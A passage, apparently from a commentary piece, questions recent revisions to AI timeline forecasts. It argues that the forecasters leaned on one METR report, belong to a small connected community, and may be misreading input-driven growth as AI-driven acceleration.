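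These revisions add little to the evidence that prompted them. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new dates, and outsiders cannot see most of the data behind it. If five forecasters all choose 2027 after reading the same report, their agreement is not independent confirmation. The forecasters also belong to a small community. Mother Jones points out that Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra of METR, who has issued similar warnings. That doesn't make any of them wrong, but their agreement counts for less than it would among strangers working from separate data.

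The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they leave open how much came from AI. If they are right, the case for the new dates is weaker. The dates are also very sensitive to the size of the speed-up. Lifland's median moved by about three years largely because of METR's estimate, which was very uncertain.
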